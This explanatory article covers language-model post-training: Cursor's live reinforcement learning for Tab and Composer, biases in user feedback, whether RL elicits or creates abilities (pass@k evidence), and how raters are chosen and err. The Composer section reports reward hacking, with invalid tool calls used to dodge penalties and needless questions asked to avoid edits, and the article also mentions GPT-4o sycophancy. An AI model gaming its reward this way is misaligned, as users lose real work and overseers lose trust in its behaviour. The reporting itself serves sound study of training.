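Here π(suggestion) is the probability that the model gave to the suggestion it showed, and ∇ ln π is the direction to move the weights to make that suggestion more probable. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The average is correct only for suggestions from the current model. After an update, Cursor has data only from the previous version, so it has to release the new one to customers and collect their reactions. In September 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours.

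The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that means 28% higher in proportion and programmers worked as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. With an invented starting acceptance rate of 30%, the figures would look like this:

| | Previous model | New model |
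|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | 70 | 49 |

### Composer in live use

Composer writes and edits code over a whole session, so its users' reactions are harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor went beyond training in copies of its customers' working environment because a developer can imitate a computer quite accurately, but it's much harder to imitate the person who gives the instructions and judges the result.

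Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The company then runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to what the current model would produce. The rewards are still so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

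Cursor compared the results for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, as are those for Tab, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. Small changes like these take a lot of data to detect. Suppose one message in ten were a dissatisfied follow-up and the new model reduced that by 3.13%, to 9.69%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 150,000 messages in each group by a standard calculation, and more if many of them came from the same people, so a company with a few hundred beta testers couldn't do it.

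Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty because the example is left out of training. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

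In the other exploit, Composer avoided penalties for risky edits by asking the user a question instead, since part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never favoured editing over asking more questions. Uncorrected, this would have led the model to edit less and less. The staff noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward to stabilise it, but they haven't published the new formula.

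Both exploits rely on the kind of scoring that worked well for Tab, where a reward of 0 for doing nothing keeps bad suggestions off the screen. But Composer's users had asked for work, so letting the model avoid it without a penalty was a flaw in the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits more likely but also harder to get away with, because people who are trying to finish a job will object. This is plausible for a broken tool call that stops the work, but less convincing for a needless question, which most people would probably just answer. The staff discovered that problem by monitoring the model rather than from complaints.

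### Who is missing from the feedback

People who stop using a product no longer give feedback such as thumbs or votes, and their departure can make the product look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 users like a new model. If 30 of the dissatisfied users leave, 60 of the remaining 70 like it, so approval rises from 60% to about 86% although the model hasn't changed. Training on the remaining users' reactions then adapts the model further to the people who already liked it. An A/B test can avoid this error if the developer counts everyone assigned to each group, including those who left.

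Most users who stay may never rate anything. Suppose a model satisfies 900 of 1,000 people, and 1% of the satisfied people and 10% of the others rate it. The developer receives nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down, so most ratings are negative even though most people are satisfied. If satisfied people rated more often than the others, the ratings would instead overstate how many people like the model. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct either error, because the same kinds of people keep supplying them. A developer can include people who never rate by recording users' behaviour, as Cursor does, and can also pay reviewers to judge a random sample of real conversations.

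Early users are unusual even before any of them stop using the product. OpenAI's waitlist for InstructGPT began with its own employees, and ChatGPT's private testers included founders who used it all day. Such people tolerate faults that would drive others away, and they ask for different things. A model trained on their requests may serve a start-up programmer better than a schoolteacher. Cursor hopes to use this effect to adapt Composer to particular organisations, with feedback from their own staff.

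The hardest people to include in feedback are those whom an answer harms later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but someone may exploit a security hole in that edit months afterwards. Until then, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success. The people harmed may be customers of the programmer's company who have never used Composer and can't give feedback on it. A chatbot's advice can likewise feel supportive that evening but turn out badly over the following year. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

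Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to help a little, because a user who returns after several hours will judge finished work instead of a single edit. But the feedback will be rarer and will still come from the person who asked for the work.

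## Does fine-tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Raters, tests and users can evaluate only the answers a model produces. Cursor, for example, can reward a suggestion only after its model has made it. If training on this feedback only changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, then pretraining limits what the finished model can do. But if the training can also lead the model to new solutions, a developer can add abilities by paying for better tasks and more computing.

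Some researchers think post-training mostly raises the probability of answers the base model could already give, while others think it can also produce solutions the base model practically never gives. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the first effect elicitation and the second creation. Both sides agree that post-training raises scores, often by a lot.

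The word "practically" matters because a language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Li and Liu therefore ask what the model can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training, so the dispute is partly about numbers, such as how many attempts the base model should get.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual test gives both models many attempts at each problem and reports pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

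1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Suppose a base model solves every problem in a test with probability 0.02. After fine-tuning, it solves half of the problems with probability 0.9 and the rest never:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at the 35th attempt. In this invented case, training made the model reliable on half of the problems but unable to solve the other half, and pass@1 alone would not have shown that loss.

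Training may have added abilities despite the crossing. With a different pair of models and 100 problems, the base model could have no chance of solving ten problems and a 0.02 chance of solving each of the others per attempt, while the tuned model always solves those ten and 40 others. After 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would have solved about 78 and the tuned model 50, even though the tuned model had gained ten that the base model never solves. Finding such gains requires comparing the models problem by problem.

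The crossing also doesn't show which model is more useful, because that depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 100 attempts and keep one that passes, but someone who asks a single question and can't check the answer is better off with the model that is right 45% of the time.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible selections of k answers would include a correct one:

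pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

A model that fails a problem n times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 3/n, by the usual 95% standard. The rate could be as high as 4.6% after 64 failures and about 0.3% after 1,024. A training run can sample millions of answers, so a solution that never appears in a test may well appear in training. Much of the evidence below depends on whether a model solves a problem rarely or never.

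### Two results from 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases. A thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

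OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also suggests that fine-tuning adds little to a model's abilities. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%.

These results apply to the fine-tuning of their time, which rewarded answers that people liked, but not to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training raised Olmo 3's score on competition maths by about seven points. Neither of the 2023 comparisons gave the base model many attempts at the same problem, so neither could distinguish a missing ability from one that rarely showed.

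### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested the models on maths, programming and questions about images, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. For maths they started from base models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For programming and images they started from models that already had some fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning works poorly without it.

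In all three fields, the trained models were well ahead with one attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The team also ran its own training on 2,000 competition-style problems and kept another 821 for testing:

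| Reinforcement learning steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The last 150 steps added nine points on the training problems and about one on the test problems, while test pass@256 fell by nearly three points.

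Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but their figures for six training algorithms show little change, at least until training has gone on for some time. With 256 attempts at each test problem, models trained with three of the six algorithms scored slightly above the base model, the best by 0.6 points, and the worst of the six scored 2.1 points below it. Training also brought out only part of the base model's existing ability. The base model solved 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, but none of the six trained models solved more than 29% on the first attempt.

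Comparing the models problem by problem is more informative than comparing their curves. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On 51 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. That one could be luck, since the starting model might have solved it with a few more attempts.

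Fine-tuning on another model's answers had a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1 beat its base model at every k. The training examples contained solutions that the smaller model didn't have to find itself.

A correct answer from the base model proves that it can give one, so the 23 problems it solved are strong evidence. A failure by the trained model is weaker evidence because the researchers sampled with a common setting that discards the least likely 5% of the options at each token. Any solution that needs one of those tokens can't appear, however many attempts the model gets. Making the trained model's choices more random helped a little but didn't close the gap. Two changes to the training didn't close it either. Using 32 sampled answers per problem instead of 8 somewhat improved the trained model's results at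 high k, while adding a KL penalty, which one might expect to preserve the base model's variety, made its pass@128 much lower.

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on such a test could be very weak evidence of ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. In a set of school maths problems, the base model had answered 25 very hard ones correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five problems out of six, leaving out a seventh whose solution was too sketchy to judge. The trained model did about as well on both. They also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork, and the curves crossed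 for code too. A wrong program can still pass weak tests, though, as the function that summed the three lowest numbers did.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, thought checking a few problems by hand wasn't enough. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each attempt's reasoning several times. They then compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths.

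The base model caught up as before under the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The base model needed only a few attempts to produce sound solutions on two easier problem sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

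So the base model's lead at high k on hard competition problems probably owes a good deal to luck. How much is hard to say, because the estimate depends on the judge. Asking the judge several times and trying different voting rules evens out random mistakes but would not remove a consistent bias. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected base model answers that skipped steps but were reached by sound reasoning. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

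Wen and colleagues add a proof of why rewarding answers should improve reasoning at all. Let *c* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is

μ = *c*α + (1 − *c*)β

With *c* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26. On average, sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this and unsound ones 0.16 less, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. This holds whenever α is larger than β and the model produces both kinds of attempt. But an individual unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer earns 0.74 more than the average, so it is also reinforced. When the team repeated the training, the model ended up answering most of the easier practice problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial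 share of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

The proof also doesn't help when *c* is zero, because there is then no sound reasoning to reinforce. This defence of reinforcement learning therefore still needs the base model to produce a few good solutions, and the dispute is over how often it does so.

### Longer training

Another reply is that the trained models in these tests had not been trained for long enough, or on varied enough tasks. To test this, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *ProRL* for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, several times as many as in the table above, on a mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. They report that it scored higher than the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. Scores improved most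 on logic puzzles, by an average of about 55 points at pass@1, compared with about 15 for maths.

Unlike Yue and colleagues' maths experiments, this comparison started with a model that had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so it shows what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not a base model. The gains were also uneven, and Wen and colleagues note that the Nvidia team acknowledged some loss at high k. Still, the puzzle results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can never extend a model's range. The starting model had probably seen few such puzzles, so it had more to learn there than in maths.

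Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another Nvidia model trained on maths and code. Its developers found statistically significant improvements at up to 1,024 attempts per problem, with a lasting gap on a recent set of programming problems. If the starting model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, that means it solves the problem less than about once in 340 tries. That rate is low enough to matter to a user, but the model may still be able to produce a solution, and a training run of ordinary size could come across it.

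### Elicitation and creation as a matter of degree

By 2026 several researchers had stopped looking for a single answer. Li and Liu argue that the name of the method and the size of the gain don't show whether training has created an ability. Supervised fine-tuning can bring in solutions from a stronger model, as training on R1's reasoning did, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only change the probabilities of answers the model could already produce.

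Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first, the base model already gives the desired answer often, and training only makes it more consistent. In the second, the model gives the answer rarely, but often enough that it turns up in a large sample. They count both of these as elicitation. In the third, the model must get through a chain of individually unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes, as in a long software repair. They think reinforcement learning can create abilities here if something else changes how the model searches, such as tools, rewards for intermediate steps, or a checker that filters partial solutions. In the fourth, the model has nothing useful to start from and needs new information.

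On this account, a sudden improvement is poor evidence that fine-tuning added a new ability. Weakening the KL penalty can turn a rare answer into the usual one, as in the "fix this function" example, so a benchmark score could jump even though the model could already produce the answer.

Li and Liu ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that their boundary between creating an ability and eliciting one depends on how many attempts the developer samples. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach for a developer who samples 100 but within reach for one who samples a million, so the same training result could count as creation for the first and elicitation for the second. A claim to have created an ability is therefore incomplete unless it states how many attempts the base model got.

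### A proof of a base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how the cost of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns, every request has exactly one correct answer, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, then the number of answers that must be checked to get the error rate down to ε grows roughly as

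(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the right token stands out from the wrong ones. An α of 1% makes 1/α equal to 100, which is manageable. An α of one in a trillion makes it a trillion.

Long answers make tiny values of α likely. If an answer has 20 tokens and each could be any of ten, a model guessing at random has one chance in 10^20 of getting them all right. To get the overall error down to 5%, a developer has to train the model to solve all but the hardest 5% of problems, and the number of checks this takes depends on how likely the base model is to solve the hardest of the remaining 95%. If it does no better than guessing on those, the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The researchers show that no training algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Better pretraining isn't an easy way around it either, because a base model trained on enough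 examples to avoid the exponential growth would already have a low error without reinforcement learning.

Checking each token as the model writes it does help. A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits can take up to 10^20 tries to open if the only feedback is whether it opens. If each dial clicks at the right digit, it takes at most 200. The nearest practical equivalents are Cursor's hints at the point of a mistake and a programmer's comment on a particular line, though neither is as reliable as the proof requires. The researchers assume a perfect judge of every partial answer and say that finding one efficiently is an open problem.

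In their artificial task, they can calculate probabilities instead of estimating them from samples, so they can measure the difference between rare and absent. The answers had 128 tokens, and for four of the 32 main kinds of request, the base model's probability of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. After about four million attempts with a reward only for the final answer, all four were still at zero. With a reward at each token, the average for these four rose.

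Their check on a real model is much weaker. They drew 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems from the base and finished versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and found some problems that neither version ever solved. They take this as a sign that post-training couldn't extend the model's reach. But 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so they don't show that those problems were out of reach. The proof concerns the worst case, so it shows that some tasks are hopeless for this kind of training, but not that maths or programming is one of them. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, which makes finding one easier.

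### Missing parts and missing combinations

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted simple shapes to the regions that different concepts occupy in a model's internal activity. They found that reinforcement learning on maths left most of those regions nearly unchanged but sharpened a few in particular layers. This is consistent with fine-tuning bringing out existing abilities, but it could also happen if the model had learned to combine the same concepts in new ways.

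Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tests that possibility by asking whether a model lacks the parts of a solution or only their combination. The parts are two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied to 52741, F gives 27415, and G then gives 57415. Each test problem chains two to four operations and includes both F and G.

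Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a completely correct sequence of steps. The table gives pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after the reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs for the "after" figures:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
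| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Two of the models could perform F and G perfectly when tested separately, but they learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never combined F and G and so never earned a reward. A hundred worked examples of combining them were enough for the models to start learning.

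The rows with some initial success also count against a strict version of the elicitation view. Reinforcement learning raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so the trained models solved problems that they had failed 64 times in a row before training. The model learned a method from the problems it did solve and applied it to the others without first needing a lucky success on each one, which was possible because it uses the same weights for every problem. Qu cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models likewise learned to combine functions they had only seen separately, and other experiments in which reinforcement learning on unfinished base models improved pass@k at high k.

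Gemma had some ability before reinforcement learning, although its jump from 0% to 50% looks like the creation of a new one. Qu went back to the training logs and found that the model had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in the test had a 64% chance of containing no successes, so the test was too small to reliably detect the ability.

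Her measure of missing parts had a similar problem. The models that had learned F and then 300 combinations almost always failed to perform G by itself, yet they used G correctly inside longer sequences. By that measure they lacked one of the two parts, but reinforcement learning still improved them. Qu concedes that she hasn't yet shown that testing the parts predicts anything that sampling complete solutions doesn't. The operations are also far simpler than anything in real software, where it's often unclear what the parts are.

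Before paying for a long training run, a developer can sample the model on the training problems themselves, with roughly as many attempts as the training will make, to see whether it produces anything the training could reinforce. Sampling a benchmark 64 times per problem would have made Gemma look like a poor candidate for training. If the model produces nothing to reinforce, a few hundred complete solutions written by programmers may help more than any number of additional tests.

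## What if the raters are mistaken, careless or unrepresentative?

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that raters score highly, so faults in the ratings affect the finished model. Collecting more ratings largely averages out mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but the reward model learns the mistakes that most raters share. A developer therefore needs to know who its raters are, how often they make mistakes and why.

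### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test with four parts. Candidates flagged "sensitive" text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several model answers to the same request. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to a few delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because they wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic background.

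The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, though the researchers made the final choice subjectively. A test like this excludes people who misunderstand the task, but also people who understand it and disagree with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

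Other developers filter raters similarly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes keeping raters who agree with one another and with experts. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), some projects go further and select "super raters", for example those who agree most with the researchers.

Nineteen of InstructGPT's raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Three quarters were under 35, and there were about as many women as men. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian, six as white and none as Middle Eastern. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%, or only three or four people each. Two years earlier, OpenAI had surveyed the raters for a model that summarised posts, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that those raters were more likely to be white and American. So the people whose taste a model learns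 can change a lot between projects at the same company.

Pairs of InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Researchers on the earlier summarising project had agreed with each other about as often, 73%. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and raters judged independently, each choosing the more popular answer with probability *q*, then

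agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

and 72.6% agreement would mean that *q* is about 0.84. In other words, roughly one judgement in six went against what most raters would have chosen. A second group, which came from the same suppliers but skipped the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. The two groups may have judged different answers, but the figures give no sign that screening made raters more consistent. Nor would perfect agreement prove that they were right, because people who share a misconception agree about it.

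*RLHF Deciphered* cites a finding by Durmus and colleagues that the language models then in use reflected views closer to those of Western audiences. If InstructGPT's raters were typical, the raters' nationality alone can't explain this, since Filipinos and Bangladeshis together outnumbered Americans by more than two to one. The contractors followed an American company's instructions, and at least 96% of the requests in InstructGPT's data were in English. The base model had also picked up opinions from its pretraining text before any rater saw an answer. Hiring raters from more countries may therefore change a model's opinions less than expected.

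### The move to paid specialists

By 2026, AI developers were recruiting far more raters and looking for professional knowledge as well as good judgement. Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that tens of thousands of specialists work with Mercor, which hires people to train models for the large developers. Software engineers are the most sought after, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook valued the whole industry at $17 billion at least.

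These specialists often grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria they write after consulting others in their field. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who used to teach at Stanford, asks a model questions based on cases from her own career, sometimes writing as the patient and sometimes using the jargon of an intake form. She steps in when an answer could mislead or needlessly alarm someone. A general rater might notice that an answer sounds alarming but would struggle to tell whether the alarm was justified.

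Such knowledge is expensive. Mercor told CBS News, in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, that the jobs it fills pay $105 an hour on average. Someone who knows psychiatry can earn up to $350, and "generalists" who check search results $50. Job advertisements typically don't name the AI developer, and the workers sign non-disclosure agreements. As a result, the public knows less about the people who rate today's models than about InstructGPT's raters, whom OpenAI described in 2022, and much of what has come out since is from leaks.

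### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published the most detailed of these leaks. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI is paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. He had seen instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and some users' prompts, and had spoken to someone who works with the prompts. To protect his sources, he didn't name that person or quote any prompt.

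A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. The reviewer writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives the rating scale as one to seven, the same as InstructGPT's. The summary gives reviewers context that InstructGPT's contractors lacked, but it also reduces the user's privacy.

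OpenAI wants replies that are helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm", according to one of the guides. Reviewers are also supposed to discourage flattery, emojis, patronising remarks and stock chatbot phrases. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives examples of another rule, against claiming human experience. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

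The guide mentions accuracy, but Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that other teams check the facts. If so, it matters how OpenAI combines the two kinds of judgement. Project Lily's reviewers could give a high score to a reply with a pleasant tone and a subtle error, and training would reinforce the error unless another part of the reward penalised it.

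One reviewer called the work "very rote", despite pay of more than $50 an hour, and said the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. Changing them is reasonable when OpenAI learns what users dislike. But if a reply with two emojis earns a 6 one month and a 4 the next, a reward model trained on both scores can't account for the rule change unless OpenAI discards the old ratings or records which rules applied.

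The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, especially in short texts, and tells reviewers to report any personal details that get through. Some users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT not to share the content.

IBTimes Australia reports that the setting that permits this use is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. If customers keep these defaults, few workplaces or schools will be represented in the requests that reviewers see.

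Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page, which Tom's Hardware found had carried the notice for at least two years. OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but on a page that is easy to miss. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also has people review chats from users who have switched on a setting, after removing account identifiers. Google says in its privacy information for Gemini that people review some saved chats.

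Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argues that hiding usernames doesn't settle the legal question in Europe. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On this reading, OpenAI had to inform users at the start, even if its contractors can't identify them. The case wasn't about ChatGPT, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a help page is enough notice.

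### Contractors who used AI or chose badly on purpose

A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for letting AI do their work. Cox spoke to three anonymous contractors and saw further internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can include more than 10,000 people. All three contractors said the rules forbid using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One of them claimed that this happens "all the time", but Cox gives no count. A contractor who admitted using AI showed him what they presented as a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of their work.

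Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Mercor's statement supports the report that dismissals happen, but not the claim that they are common. OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

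Contractors who use AI to write their comments are hard to catch. The staff who check their work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because OpenAI's projects treat it as unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a suspect what gave them away. Checking for these signs will miss a contractor who rewrites the AI's comments and waits a few minutes before submitting them, and it may lead staff to accuse honest people who write in a similar style.

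Cox connects the problem with "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models train on text from other models. IBTimes Australia points out that the reports don't prove this has happened at OpenAI. A more immediate problem is that people who all consult the same chatbot don't give separate opinions, so OpenAI may pay a hundred raters and get only one model's judgement.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose at random without paying attention, or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too. Cox doesn't name the AI companies, so OpenAI may not have been among them.

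### How much random and reversed ratings matter

The contractor was probably right to doubt it. Suppose that careful raters prefer the better of two answers 75% of the time. If a fifth of all ratings become random, half of those still favour the better answer by luck, and its share falls to

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70

If the same fifth comes from people who reverse their honest choice, only a quarter of those ratings favour the better answer:

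0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

The better answer still wins in both cases. Random ratings can't reverse the order, however many there are, as long as some raters are careful, and reversed ratings would have to make up more than half of the total to do so.

The learned scores do change. Under the comparison formula used to train reward models, an answer that raters prefer with probability *p* should score ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) more than the other. The table adds a second pair of answers, on which careful raters almost all agree, perhaps because one answer would delete the user's files.

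| Ratings | Better answer wins | Score gap | Much better answer wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 75% | 1.10 | 99% | 4.60 |
| A fifth random | 70% | 0.85 | 89% | 2.11 |
| A fifth reversed | 65% | 0.62 | 79% | 1.35 |

Random ratings reduce the gap by 23% in the first pair and 54% in the second. Reversed ratings reduce it by 44% and 71%. Noise distorts the clearest judgements most, because a reward model trained on data in which people choose the file-deleting reply 11% of the time scores that reply as though some people like it.

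Smaller gaps weaken reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, training on the careful ratings would ideally multiply the better answer's odds against the other by 81 in the first pair. The factor falls to about 30 when a fifth of the ratings are random, and to about 12 when a fifth are reversed. Lowering β can partly compensate, but the gaps don't all shrink by the same proportion, so no single value corrects every pair.

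Noise also increases the number of ratings a developer needs to establish which answer people prefer. For the first pair, the developer would need about 1.75 times as many ratings with the random fifth, and about 3.4 times as many with the reversed fifth. More ratings make the estimate of 70% or 65% more precise, but they don't correct it to 75%.

If 300 raters each did the same amount of work, one saboteur among them would lower the better answer's share only slightly, from 75% to about 74.8%. Among InstructGPT's 40 raters, the same person would have lowered it to 73.75%. A saboteur can do more harm where few people are qualified to rate. If one supplies half the ratings for an obscure programming language, the good and bad answers in that language get equal shares, even though the overall data look fine.

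### Errors that raters share

Now suppose one of two programs has a security hole but comes with a friendlier explanation. Most raters miss the hole, as OpenAI's code reviewers often missed bugs, and only 40% prefer the safe program. A developer could estimate that share to within about 10 points from 100 ratings, and to within about 1 point from 10,000. The extra ratings would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking, and reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to write the unsafe program.

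Shared errors can come from gaps in knowledge, as here, or from the instructions. OpenAI's training instructions for InstructGPT put helpfulness first, so a rater who followed them perfectly would have preferred a helpful answer with a small falsehood to a less helpful one that was entirely true. More care or more ratings would not have corrected this, because every rater was applying the same rule.

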